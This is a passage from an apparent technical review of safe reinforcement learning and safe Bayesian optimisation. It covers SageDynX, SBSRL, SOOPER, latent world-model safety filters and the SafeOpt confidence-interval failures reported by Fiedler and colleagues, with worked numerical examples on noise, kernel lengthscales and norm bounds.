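With probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays within its limits at every step, without resets. After a finite number of planning rounds, the agent has a policy whose reward over H steps is close to the best possible. These guarantees require strong assumptions: the designer must know bounds on the RKHS norm of the dynamics and on the size of the noise, and the agent must start in a safe region where it already knows the dynamics accurately and can steer between any two states.

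The researchers tested SageDynX on models of a drone with six state coordinates and a racing car with four. The drone had to trace a heart shape inside a box. They measured regret by the system's distance from the path of an agent that knew the dynamics. Over ten seeds (repeated runs with different random numbers), SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either baseline. One baseline never learned. The other explored for a fixed time first, 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car, so part of SageDynX's advantage over it comes from the choice of exploration time. Computing a sequence of controls for the car took 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real-time use.

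### Checking a policy against sampled dynamics

F contains infinitely many functions, so no planner can test a policy on each of them. The SageDynX experiments used a finite number of samples from the Gaussian process instead. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) based their learning algorithm, SBSRL, on the same idea. It draws M functions at random, each a complete description of how the system might move, and accepts only policies that are safe under all M. As data arrive, the agent clips each function to the current confidence intervals.

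Safety has a weaker meaning here than in SageDynX. Each step has a cost, and the expected total over an episode must not exceed a budget d, though individual episodes may exceed it. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the agent runs meets this requirement.

The proof needs at least one of the M functions to be within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. If a policy is safe under that function with some margin, it is also safe in reality. The required number of samples is

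M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where n is the number of state coordinates, B bounds the RKHS norm of the error in the initial model, and exp(−φ(ζ)) is the chance that a random draw from a zero-mean Gaussian process stays within ζ of zero everywhere. Suppose that this chance is 5%, which makes φ about 3, and take B = 2 and δ = 0.05. A system with two coordinates then needs about 66,000 samples, and one with four needs about 1.5 billion.

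Even these figures are optimistic, because ζ must be tiny. The safety margin grows with the square of the episode length T, and the theorem requires

ζ < σ_w·Δ / (√n·T²·C),

where σ_w is the noise, C the largest cost per step, and Δ the amount by which a known starting policy stays below the budget. For two coordinates, 100 steps, noise of 0.1, costs of up to 1 and a Δ of 10, ζ must be below 0.00007. Very few random functions would match the truth that closely.

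On two standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within its budget in every episode over five seeds. A version that checked only the mean of the Gaussian process exceeded the budget in both tasks. This is good evidence that checking several possible dynamics matters, but it is a weak test of the theorem. The experiments used only 30 samples, and the main experiments drew fresh random values at each step instead of following M fixed functions, a shortcut that the theory doesn't cover.

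Vignola and colleagues also compared three ways of sampling. Two had no violations, but the third, which redraws the functions from the updated Gaussian process each episode, slightly exceeded the budget on the cart task. The reported means and standard deviations match what one violating seed out of five would produce.

SBSRL requires the policy to pass through at least a set amount of model uncertainty in each episode, whereas some other methods encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the reward. The requirement has no effect if the most rewarding policy already meets it. Once no safe policy can meet it, the agent stops exploring. The uncertain region is again a set of policies, those that stay within the budget under some of the sampled functions but not others.

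Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data, so for harder tasks the researchers replaced the samples with five neural networks trained to predict the same motion. The theorem doesn't apply to this version, which they tested on a real remote-controlled racing car. The car received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind some tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed for light contact, so a car that brushed a tyre in every episode could count as safe.

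In the car experiment, SBSRL started with 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe but mediocre policy. Over 75 episodes and three seeds, it improved on that policy's reward and stayed within the cost budget, while a version that used only the average of the five networks' cost estimates had higher costs. In a simulated cart task, five networks were enough to stay within the budget. Using more networks kept costs further below the budget but slightly reduced the reward.

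### Handing over to a cautious policy

Designers often have a policy that is safe but slow, perhaps from a simulator or old data. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use such a prior policy as a fallback. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a learned policy act as long as the agent could still switch to the prior policy without exceeding the budget.

Before each action, the agent checks whether

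c + γᵗ·Q(s, a) < d.

Here c is the discounted cost so far, and Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a now and following the prior policy from then on. If the test fails, the prior policy acts instead. For example, suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the discount factor is 0.95. At step 10, γᵗ is 0.60. An action with Q = 8 gives a total of 8.8 and passes. An action with Q = 11 gives 10.6, which is over budget, so the prior policy acts. If more data later reduce that estimate to 9, the total falls to 9.4 and the agent may try the action.

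The uncertain region here corresponds to actions whose pessimistic total exceeds the budget but whose true total might not. The agent may practise these actions in its learned model but not in the real environment.

To compute Q without searching for the worst f in F, the agent uses the mean dynamics and adds a penalty of λ times the model's uncertainty to the cost of each step. The theorem sets

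λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n)·b/σ,

where C̄ is the larger of the maximum cost and the maximum kernel value, and σ is the noise. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, four coordinates, a multiplier of 3 and noise of 0.1, λ is about 8,900. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add almost 9 to the cost of a single step. A penalty this large would stop the agent from doing anything new until its model was extremely accurate.

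The learned policy trains in simulation, where each episode ends when the agent would hand over to the prior policy. The learned policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would collect from there. Training therefore favors avoiding a handover whenever the learned policy can safely do better itself. The researchers prove that the total reward lost during learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the information gain grows slowly enough. SNO-MDP's theorem does not count the reward lost in the algorithm's first stage.

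The safety theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. When the motion is random, the switching rule doesn't appear to be enough to ensure this. Suppose the budget is 10, the model is perfect and there is no discounting. If the prior policy takes over after a certain action, the total cost averages 5 in calm air and 14.6 in a gust, which are equally likely. The overall average is 9.8, so the action passes the test. After a gust, the agent hands over to the prior policy and the total averages 14.6. In calm air, however, the agent may take another risky action that raises the expected total from 5 to 9.8. The average over both cases is then 12.2, which is over the budget.

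Because the test starts afresh at every step, the agent uses up any safety margin it gains in lucky episodes, and nothing offsets the unlucky ones. Pessimism about the model can hide this problem early in learning, but less so as the model improves. The problem doesn't arise in a system with no randomness.

No such overrun appeared in the experiments. In five simulated tasks where the prior policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout and earned at least as much reward as the other methods that did. Wendl and colleagues estimated costs from batches of 128 trajectories, which is a reasonable way to check an average. SOOPER also stayed within the budget on a task where it saw only small greyscale images. On the real racing car, over five seeds, it roughly doubled the prior policy's reward while meeting the constraint.

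### Every step, each moment or the average

Some guarantees fall between a limit on every step and a limit on average cost. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) studies systems with continuous random disturbances, where the safety score is a probability. The agent runs a chosen control several times and estimates the probability that the system is in the safe region at each moment, and the probability that the run ends in a state from which it can be reset. A kernel model extends both estimates to controls the agent hasn't tried. The agent may use a new control only if the lower confidence bounds on both probabilities are high enough, a rule similar to the three-way rule for rovers. The uncertain region contains the controls that fail this test but might be safe.

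The paper's stated aim is to keep whole trajectories in the safe region, but its formula limits the risk at each moment separately, so the risk over a whole trajectory can be much higher.

| Method | What the guarantee limits | Needs resets |
|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Any departure from the certified region, at every step | Not for safety, but exploration theory assumes free access to the region |
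| Koller and colleagues | Any violation, at every step | No |
| SageDynX | Any violation, at every step | No |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | The chance of being unsafe at each moment | Yes |
| SBSRL | Expected total cost per episode | Yes |
| SOOPER | Expected discounted cost per episode | Yes |

The methods in the last two rows have run on a real car with neural networks, a setting their Gaussian process theory doesn't cover. SageDynX has the stronger guarantee, but its tests used systems with at most six state coordinates. Lowering the budget in SBSRL or SOOPER rules out all violations only if the budget reaches zero, and then a safe starting policy may not exist.

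### Reading safety from a compressed state

All these methods assume that the agent can measure its state, but a robot with a camera has only images. It can learn a latent world model, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts how z changes with each action. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on examples labelled safe or unsafe, then gives z a safety score, which is negative when the classifier detects a failure.

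A score for the present isn't enough, because a pan that is still cool may already be on its way to burning. The robot therefore learns a second score that looks ahead:

Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }.

An action's Q value is the worst safety score along the best future available after taking it. If Q for the intended action is above a set alarm threshold, the robot takes that action. Otherwise, it switches to the action with the highest Q. The idea resembles returnability on a grid, but the robot now uses a learned model of the world to predict which futures are possible.

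In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested what happens when the hazard isn't visible in the images. In their first experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had both a colour camera and a thermal camera, but failed to lift it in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone.

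This would have been hard to detect with the usual test of a classifier. A simple classifier correctly labelled 87% of the examples as safe or unsafe from colour images alone, and 97% from thermal images. But most examples were safe, so a classifier could score well by rarely predicting danger. When the researchers gave both classes equal weight, the score for colour images fell to 63%, while the score for thermal images was 98%. They also estimated that colour images removed 22% of the uncertainty about the safety label, and thermal images 80%.

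On average, the colour-only robot intervened at a lower temperature than the robot with both cameras, although its timing varied widely, so late intervention alone doesn't explain its failures. After intervening, it chose the wrong action and left the pan on the hotplate. Its world model hadn't learned that lifting the pan cools it. In one comparison, the model predicted a failure even for a sequence of actions that lifted the pan safely.

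Kim and colleagues partly solved this by using the thermal camera only during training. The model still received colour images alone but had to predict the thermal images too. The resulting robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without a thermal camera. It had learned what to do, but it still couldn't judge when to act because its input contained no more information about temperature than before. It often lifted the pan early, which is harmless in this task.

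In the second experiment, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera could detect the rice only after it had spilled, while a touch sensor on the finger gave some indication of whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. With touch added, this happened only once.

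Here the researchers did not change the model but adjusted the alarm threshold, using conformal calibration. They set the threshold at roughly the sixth-lowest of the failure probabilities predicted for the 50 spills, so that only about 12% of spills would fall below it. The threshold was 0.24 with touch and 0.02 without. The robot abandoned the pour if any movement had a higher predicted probability of failure.

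| Bottle | Camera only: poured | Camera and touch: poured |
|---|---|---|
| Full (pouring is unsafe) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty (pouring is safe) | 18% | 60% |

Both versions came close to the target of 12% in 50 new trials with a full bottle. But the camera-only robot poured from an empty bottle almost as rarely as from a full one. It couldn't tell the two bottles apart, so calibration made it safer by making it refuse nearly every pour. The 12% is also an average over situations like those used for calibration, and is far above the near-zero risk that the rover algorithms are designed to achieve.

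These models have no explicit uncertain region. The classifier gives a single number without a margin of error, so a low score can mean that the bottle is empty or that the model lacks the information to tell. After calibration, the movements just above the threshold serve as the uncertain region, since the robot must treat them as dangerous even though many are harmless. A rover can shrink its uncertain region by taking another reading from the same sensor, but this robot needs a different sensor because more pictures of a closed, opaque bottle would not show what is inside.

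## SafeOpt: 10,000 runs with intervals that were too narrow

The Gaussian process guarantees described so far hold only if the confidence intervals contain the true values. It is hard to tell how often the intervals fail on a rover or a racing car, because the return check, the planner and the learned dynamics also affect what happens. SafeOpt, the tuning algorithm that SafeMDP drew on, has none of these parts. If SafeOpt tries an unsafe setting, the cause must be the safe seed, the Lipschitz constant or the intervals. An experimenter who gets the seed and the constant right can therefore measure how often the intervals lead SafeOpt to try unsafe settings.

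### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt for problems such as choosing patterns of electrical stimulation after a spinal cord injury, where a bad pattern can be painful. Each setting x has an unknown score f(x), which measures both reward and safety. SafeOpt looks for the setting with the highest score, and every setting it tries must score at least h.

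SafeOpt certifies settings with the Lipschitz rule that SafeMDP later adopted. It then tries whichever certified expander or maximiser has the widest interval. Maximisers are certified settings that could still turn out to be the best. For example, if three certified settings have the intervals [0.5, 1.1], [0.2, 0.9] and [−0.1, 0.4], the first two are maximisers, but the third is not, because its upper bound of 0.4 is below the first setting's lower bound of 0.5.

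An interval that is too narrow can lead to an unsafe trial. Suppose the threshold h is 0, the Lipschitz constant L is 5, and the lower end of the interval at some certified setting is 0.5. SafeOpt then certifies every setting within 0.1 of that one. If the true score at the original setting is only 0.2, the score may drop below the threshold just over 0.04 away, so some of the newly certified settings may be unsafe. This can happen even when L is correct, because SafeOpt applies it to a lower end that is too high.

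Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds one close to the best it can safely reach. The proof uses the same very large multiplier as SafeMDP's proof. In their experiments on synthetic functions, film ratings and data from rats with spinal injuries, they describe unsafe trials as very unlikely or very rare, but don't say there were none. They don't state the multiplier they used, but Fiedler and colleagues infer from the description that it did not come from the theorem.

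### Fixed multipliers and a confusing symbol

As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants before theirs replaced the theoretical multiplier with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. In a well-known example, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*) tuned two settings of a real quadrotor's controller, over a range that deliberately included settings certain to crash it. With intervals of two standard deviations on each side, the algorithm tried no unsafe setting in 30 experiments. They also dropped the Lipschitz rule, so safety depended on the intervals alone. Like the SafeMDP researchers, they noted that a constant multiplier roughly limits the risk in each trial, but not over the whole run.

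The two ways of writing the multiplier, β and √β, make these constants easy to confuse.

| Work | What it fixes | Standard deviations on each side |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP and SafeExpOpt-MDP | β = 2, with multiplier √β | 1.41 |
| Quadrotor tuning | √β = 2 | 2 |
| Fiedler and colleagues' tests | β = 2, with multiplier β | 2 |

Fiedler and colleagues list SafeMDP and the quadrotor work as examples of β = 2, but the rover's intervals were about 30% narrower than the quadrotor's. They were also narrower than the intervals that failed in the tests below.

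### How often two standard deviations were too few

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the intervals without running SafeOpt. They generated 100 random functions on [0, 1], each with an RKHS norm of exactly 10 under a squared-exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 0.14. For each function, they created 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings at random points. They fitted a Gaussian process to each data set, using the correct kernel, lengthscale and noise level, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the mean at every point on a fine grid.

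On average, the function fell outside the interval at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets (27%). Apart from the multiplier, conditions were as favorable to the model as a designer could hope for.

The preprint and the published paper report the same counts but give different ranges for the check. In the preprint, the check covered −2 to 2, although the readings all came from between 0 and 1. Far outside the sampled range, the model has no information and its interval is [−2, 2], so failures there would have little bearing on SafeOpt, which expands from places it has measured. In the published version, both the readings and the check covered 0 to 1. If the published version is correct, the failures occurred within the sampled range and are much more relevant.

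Whether the interval held depended mostly on the function rather than on luck with the readings. The standard deviation of the failure count across functions was 3,882. If every function had the same 27% chance of failure on each data set, it would have been only about 45. If 27 functions had failed every time and the other 73 never, it would have been about 4,440. The actual figure is close to the second, so some functions must have broken the interval on most data sets while many others almost never did.

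### Why a 95% interval does not protect a whole run

If the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, an interval of two standard deviations on either side of the mean has about a 95% chance of containing the score at one point at one time. SafeOpt needs a much stronger guarantee, for two reasons.

First, SafeOpt relies on many intervals at once. The test range is about seven lengthscales long, and errors at points several lengthscales apart are nearly independent. With seven independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one fails is 30%. Each new reading also produces a new set of intervals, any of which can lead SafeOpt to certify an unsafe setting, and SafeOpt never withdraws a certification.

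The second problem is that the 95% is an average over all the functions that the Gaussian process might generate, while a real machine has only one. For a particular function, the interval can be wrong every time. If the agent in the corridor from the first section measures a score of 1 at position 0 without noise, and the lengthscale is 2, the interval of two standard deviations at position 1 starts at −0.06. But a function with a norm of 10 can have a value of 1 at position 0 and −3.8 at position 1. For that function, the interval at position 1 is always wrong, even if the agent measures position 0 again. The wide differences between functions in the test suggest that this problem caused most of the failures.

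A norm of 10 is not extreme in itself, because the smoothest function that passes through 100 values drawn at random from a Gaussian process typically has about that norm. That function's roughness is spread over many small features, however, while the functions in the test combined a random selection of basis functions. Fiedler and colleagues remark that such functions look bumpier than those made by adding up copies of the kernel, and seem to be harder for the intervals to contain. The 27% figure is therefore a result for one family of synthetic functions, not an estimate of how often intervals fail on real machines.

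### From broken intervals to unsafe trials

An interval that misses the true value doesn't always lead to an unsafe trial. A lower end that is too high may do no harm at a setting whose true value is far above the threshold. The second test therefore ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on a single function, with the multiplier fixed at 2.

Fiedler and colleagues set the threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that a good part of the range was unsafe. They gave SafeOpt the correct kernel and noise level, a safe starting point and a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope they had measured. Even so, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs included at least one unsafe trial.

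They had picked this function because it produced many violations, as the published appendix explains. They defend the choice by arguing that a safety guarantee must hold for every function that meets its assumptions, so one clear exception disproves it. This is correct, but a typical user should not expect a violation rate of 28.6%. Over 100 functions, the average rate was 3.95% and the highest was 28.62%. With that maximum, at least 14 of the functions must have had violations to produce that average.

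An average of about one unsafe run in 25 would be tolerable if a violation meant an uncomfortable film recommendation, but not if it destroyed the machine.

### A multiplier that the algorithm can compute

The obvious remedy is to use a multiplier with a proof behind it. The difficulty had been that the older formulas were either far too large or contained the maximum information gain, which is awkward to calculate. Fiedler and colleagues instead took a bound from a doctoral thesis on online learning, which researchers had seldom used. For a noise variance λ in the model, the multiplier after t readings is

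B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

The terms have the following roles:

- **B** is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the true function. It covers errors that come from the function's shape, like the one in the corridor, which would remain even if the readings had no noise.
- **R** is the scale of the true noise. R/√λ is 1 if the model assumes the right noise level, and 2 if the real noise is twice as large as the model assumes.
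- **K** is the matrix of kernel values between the settings tried so far, and I is the identity matrix. The determinant, det, measures how much the readings have revealed. With λ = 0.01, two readings at the same setting give a determinant of 201, while two readings far apart give about 10,200.
- **δ** is the permitted chance that any interval fails, at any setting and at any time in the run.

The algorithm can calculate the determinant directly from the settings it has tried. The maximum information gain would instead require finding the worst case over all the settings it might have tried. The bound also holds when the algorithm chooses each setting in response to earlier readings, as SafeOpt does.

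Suppose that the noise variance is 0.01, the model uses this correct value, the norm bound B is 10 and the allowed failure probability δ is 1%. After one reading, the 2015 formula gives a multiplier of about 450, while the computable formula gives 13.7, of which 10 comes from B. The computable multiplier depends mostly on B, since doubling B would add 10 and making δ a hundred times smaller would add only about 1.1.

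Fiedler and colleagues call SafeOpt with this multiplier Real-β-SafeOpt. They ran it 10,000 times on the function that had caused 2,862 failures, with δ set to 1% and the true norm of 10, and found no violations. This puts the true violation rate for this function below about 0.03% at the 95% confidence level, far under the permitted 1%.

Then they gave the algorithm a wrong norm bound of 2.5 and left everything else unchanged, including the formula, the code and the stated δ. This time 1,338 runs had violations, more than 13 times the nominal rate, compared with none before. Nothing in the algorithm's output would have warned the user.

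### Too cautious to start

The wider comparison, over 100 functions with 10,000 runs each, shows the drawback of choosing a very high bound to avoid the danger of a low one. Final performance in the table is the function's value at the chosen setting, scaled so that the threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

| Multiplier | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
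|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Computed, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Computed, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Computed, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

Almost a third of the runs failed to start even with the correct bound, and more than two thirds failed to start when the bound was twice as high as necessary.

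This happens because SafeOpt can't certify any neighbour of the starting point until the lower end of the interval there is above the threshold, with some room to spare for the Lipschitz rule. In this comparison the noise never exceeded 0.01, and the model assumed a noise variance of 0.01. With the preprint's settings, the second term of the formula then adds only about 0.4, so the three computed multipliers are roughly 2.9, 10.4 and 20.4. After one reading at the starting point, the standard deviation there is about 0.1, so the lower end is about 0.2 below the mean with the fixed multiplier, 1.0 below with the correct norm bound and 2.0 below with the bound of 20.

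More readings at the same point narrow the interval, but slowly. With a norm bound of 20, the lower end would still be 0.46 below the mean even if SafeOpt spent all 20 trials of a run at the starting point. If the starting point scored less than 0.46 above the threshold, SafeOpt would normally be stuck for the whole run. Hundreds of trials would eventually solve this, but engineers use these methods because each trial is expensive.

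The performance column probably understates the loss. The researchers started each run in the same safe stretch as the function's highest peak, so a run that never explored could still score fairly well. A real machine might start far from its best setting.

With a norm bound of 2.5, the violation rate for the worst function was 13 times the nominal 1%, although the average across functions was only 0.859%. The guarantee applies to each function separately, so a designer who tested this bound on a varied set of functions and looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that it held.

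The method in the first row performs six percentage points better than the correct bound, with a 4% risk. Fiedler and colleagues object to treating this as a good trade-off, because the two methods solve different problems. If a user finds a working constant by trial and error, the failed trials also count as violations. If the user takes a constant that worked elsewhere, the result is cautious optimisation without a guarantee. That may be good enough in some applications, but papers should then describe it that way.

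### Why nobody knows the right norm

The researchers knew that the norm was 10 because they had built the functions themselves. An engineer with a real machine doesn't know the norm and can't determine it from measurements. Any finite set of readings gives only a lower bound, since the function must be rough enough to pass through the measured values but could be much rougher between them.

Mathematicians have several other ways to express the norm. For many kernels, for example, it is a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation. Fiedler and colleagues examined these expressions and found none that would turn realistic knowledge about a machine into a number for B, except in trivial cases. The norm also depends on the kernel. In the corridor, the fall from 1 to −1 over one step requires a norm of at least 4.1 with a lengthscale of 2, and at least 8.1 with a lengthscale of 4. A designer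 who decides that the score varies more smoothly and increases the lengthscale may therefore also need to raise B.

Other researchers describe the same dilemma. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) concludes that SafeOpt with any fixed B has no formal safety guarantee in practice, because B is hard to set. *PACSBO* (2024) points out that too high a bound makes the algorithm overly conservative and too low a bound may make it unsafe. It proposes estimating the norm from data.

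Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) make the case more strongly to control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. They argue that it is not currently possible to ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice as long as safety depends on a numerical bound on the norm. The short paper contains no new experiments, so it adds no independent evidence. They propose certifying settings using only a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise. The older approach, which restricts trials to regions that are safe with high probability under a Gaussian process, is still common according to Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026) in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*.

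### Simulated cars without violations

SafeOpt had no violations when *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) used it to tune the steering controller of a simulated car. Two of the researchers behind the 2024 tests also worked on this paper. The car had to stay within two metres of its planned path. It also had to avoid turning too sharply after a simulated sideways disturbance, because sharp turning was a sign that the controller was about to oscillate. Separate experiments tuned one, two and three settings, with 100 runs each, using the version of SafeOpt that handles several constraints.

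This result is compatible with the earlier ones. All the runs began with the same controller on the same track, so they tested a few safety functions many times. The synthetic comparison covered 100 different functions, and its failures were concentrated in some of them, so finding no failures in a few functions is not surprising. Menn and colleagues draw no general conclusion from their result. They say that violations depend on the kernel and its settings, and they cite two earlier studies in which algorithms of this type did violate constraints. Their list of settings omits the multiplier, so their runs cannot be compared directly with the synthetic tests.

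SafeOpt has had more trouble on real hardware, as in the comparison with COAT-MPC on a model racing car. Nobody knows the car's true safety function, so we can't tell from the violations there whether the multiplier was too small or the kernel was wrong.

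## Noise, unsuitable kernels and hazards that change

Even a multiplier backed by a proof protects the agent only if the model's noise level is right, its kernel is suitable and the hazards don't change. The corridor from the first section shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails. As before, the model has a squared-exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 2, assumed noise of 0.1 and a multiplier of 2, and the threshold is −0.5.

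### More noise than the model expects

Suppose the true score is 0.3 at position 0 and −0.6 at position 1, so position 1 is unsafe. If the agent knew the score at position 0 exactly, the model's interval at position 1 would be [−0.68, 1.21], which includes the true score, and the agent would stay away.

But the agent has only a noisy reading. It classifies position 1 as safe if it reads about 0.52 or more at position 0, which happens when the noise adds at least 0.22 to the true score. The table shows how often a single reading causes this mistake.

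| Real noise | Noise assumed in the model | Reading needed | Chance of wrongly classing position 1 as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 9% |

Correcting the noise setting reduces the error rate from 23% to 9%, which is still well above 1%. Most of the uncertainty at position 1 comes from its distance from the reading, so tripling the assumed noise widens the margin there only from 0.96 to 1.07.

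Taking more readings reduces errors if the agent waits for all of them before classifying a state. The average of nine readings with noise of 0.3 is as accurate as one reading with noise of 0.1, and the error rate falls back to 1% with the right noise setting and 2% with the wrong one. If the agent instead reclassifies after every reading and never lowers a bound, it has nine chances to misclassify the state.

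Averaging readings does not remove sensor bias. If the sensor always reads 0.3 too high, the first reading leads to the mistake 78% of the time, and further readings make it almost certain. SafeMDP's theorem assumes no such bias.

Wider intervals give much less protection against occasional large errors (heavy-tailed noise) than the normal distribution suggests. Suppose 19 readings out of 20 have noise of 0.1, but the twentieth has noise of 1, perhaps because a wheel has hit loose gravel. The error rate is then 3.3%. Raising the multiplier from 2 to 3 increases the reading needed for an error to 1.07. Ordinary noise of 0.1 would practically never produce that reading, but the outliers still produce it 1.1% of the time.

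Noise can also vary with the input. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) tested this together with heavy tails. The noise at input a was |a|/5 times a draw from Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which produces large values more often than a normal distribution. There is no noise at a = 0, but its standard deviation is 0.22 at a = 1, so an estimate made only near zero would be far too low elsewhere. The algorithm explored too optimistically with standard confidence bounds, which assume one noise level and thin tails. The paper warns that such exploration can lead to safety violations.

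### A lengthscale that is too long

Suppose the noise setting is correct, but the model uses a lengthscale of 2 when the true value is 1. The agent reads 1.0 at position 0. With the correct lengthscale, the interval at position 1 would be [−0.99, 2.20] and the position would be uncertain. With the wrong one, the interval is [−0.08, 1.83] and the agent may enter. The model's estimated probability that position 1 is unsafe is 0.2%, but the true probability is about 8%.

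The agent moves to position 1 and measures −0.4. The updated interval there is [−0.54, −0.15]. Its intersection with the earlier interval is empty, and SafeMDP has no step for this case.

Keeping the old interval would be a mistake, because the agent has just measured a score well below it. Keeping only the new one is better at position 1, where the agent has a direct reading, but the model still has the wrong kernel. That kernel, which earlier made the agent too confident that position 1 was safe, now makes it too confident that position 2 is unsafe. The new interval at position 2 is [−1.96, −0.60], so the agent classes the position as almost certainly unsafe. With the true lengthscale, the interval would be [−2.17, 0.81] and the position would be uncertain.

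A sensible agent would treat the contradiction as a warning that its model may be wrong. It could withdraw every certification that relies on the model alone, return to the safe seed through places it has measured directly, and wait for a new model or a human decision. The readings give some evidence that the assumed lengthscale of 2 is too long. A reading of −0.4 is about eight times as likely with a lengthscale of 1. If both readings were exact, the safety function would need an RKHS norm of at least 2.9 under the assumed kernel, which exceeds the 2 that the multiplier allows for. With a lengthscale of 1, a norm of 1.6 would be enough.

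The alarm can go off even when the model is right, since readings sometimes fall outside an interval of two standard deviations. More seriously, it comes only after the agent has entered position 1 and received the contradictory reading. If the true score there had been −0.6, the agent would already have violated the constraint.

A lengthscale that is too short has the opposite effect and makes the agent too cautious, so it explores slowly. Tests with a wrong kernel are therefore hard to interpret unless the direction of the error is clear. Tokmak and colleagues ran their algorithm with several kernels that differed from the one used to create the test function. The algorithm explored safely each time, although their theory doesn't guarantee safety in this case. Their method estimates the norm from data, which may have helped. A function that is too rough for the assumed kernel has a large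 norm under that kernel, so a good estimate of the norm would widen the intervals.

*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) increased the lengthscale from 1 to 4 when tuning the tilt and beam width of an antenna and found that its method still needed fewer trials than an existing safe algorithm. This comparison measures how quickly the methods find good settings, but not whether the longer lengthscale made them less safe.

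### Rocks and cliffs

Even a smooth safety function can drop faster than the model assumes, and rocks and cliffs cause more abrupt drops. Suppose the agent reads 1.0 at positions 0 and 1. The interval at position 2 is then [0.11, 1.47], so the model classifies that position as safe. If position 2 contains a rock with a score of −1, the two readings could not have revealed it. A function with scores of 1, 1 and −1 at these positions needs a norm of at least 6.2. A vertical cliff cannot have a finite norm under this kernel, because every function in the kernel's RKHS is continuous.

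Shortening the lengthscale does not solve the problem. If the lengthscale is short enough to allow for a rock in the next square, a reading in the current square provides almost no information about the next one, and the agent cannot leave its seed. Wachi and colleagues exclude such hazards, so a rover that used SafeExpOpt-MDP would need a separate way to detect them, such as a camera.

Engineers who tune controllers face a similar problem when a trial either succeeds or crashes. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to handle this. The simplest gives every crashed trial a fixed bad score, but the size of the penalty matters, because a sudden jump between successful and crashed trials makes the scores hard for a Gaussian process to model. Other methods add a classifier that predicts crashes,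 or insert artificial data points with pessimistic scores where trials have crashed. All of these methods learn from crashes, which is acceptable for a robot that an engineer can restart but not for a rover on Mars.

### Settings tuned on the test terrain

Simulated rovers have mostly avoided these problems because researchers tuned the models until they worked. Turchetta and colleagues say this tuning was necessary because the map was coarse. The rover had to judge a whole metre of new ground at a time. With a finer grid, it could still have moved forward under more cautious settings.

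With the tuned lengthscale of 14.5 metres, the height difference between neighbouring squares has a standard deviation of about 0.9 metres before the rover takes any readings. Halving the lengthscale would double that to 1.8 metres, and the rover would need many more readings to certify that each move stays within the steepest permitted climb of 0.47 metres.

Wachi and colleagues used almost the same settings for SafeExpOpt-MDP at the same site, with a lengthscale of 15 metres.

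If a designer keeps changing the settings until the simulated rover completes a run without a violation, that run does not show whether the rover would avoid violations in another crater. A better test would tune the settings on some maps and count violations on others.

If the agent instead learns the lengthscale as it explores, its early data can mislead it, because they all come from the safe area around the seed, where scores may vary little. Suppose it reads 1.0 at position 0 and 0.8 at position 1. These readings are 2.5 times as likely with a lengthscale of 4 as with one of 1. If the agent switches to 4, the interval at position 3 becomes [−0.27, 1.13], and the agent certifies that position even though it is two steps beyond the last reading. With the original lengthscale of 2, position 3 would still be uncertain.

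Stenger and colleagues report that many studies of safe tuning keep the settings fixed, most often with a short lengthscale and a fairly rough kernel. They add that it is not always clear how to choose these settings when the function is truly unknown.

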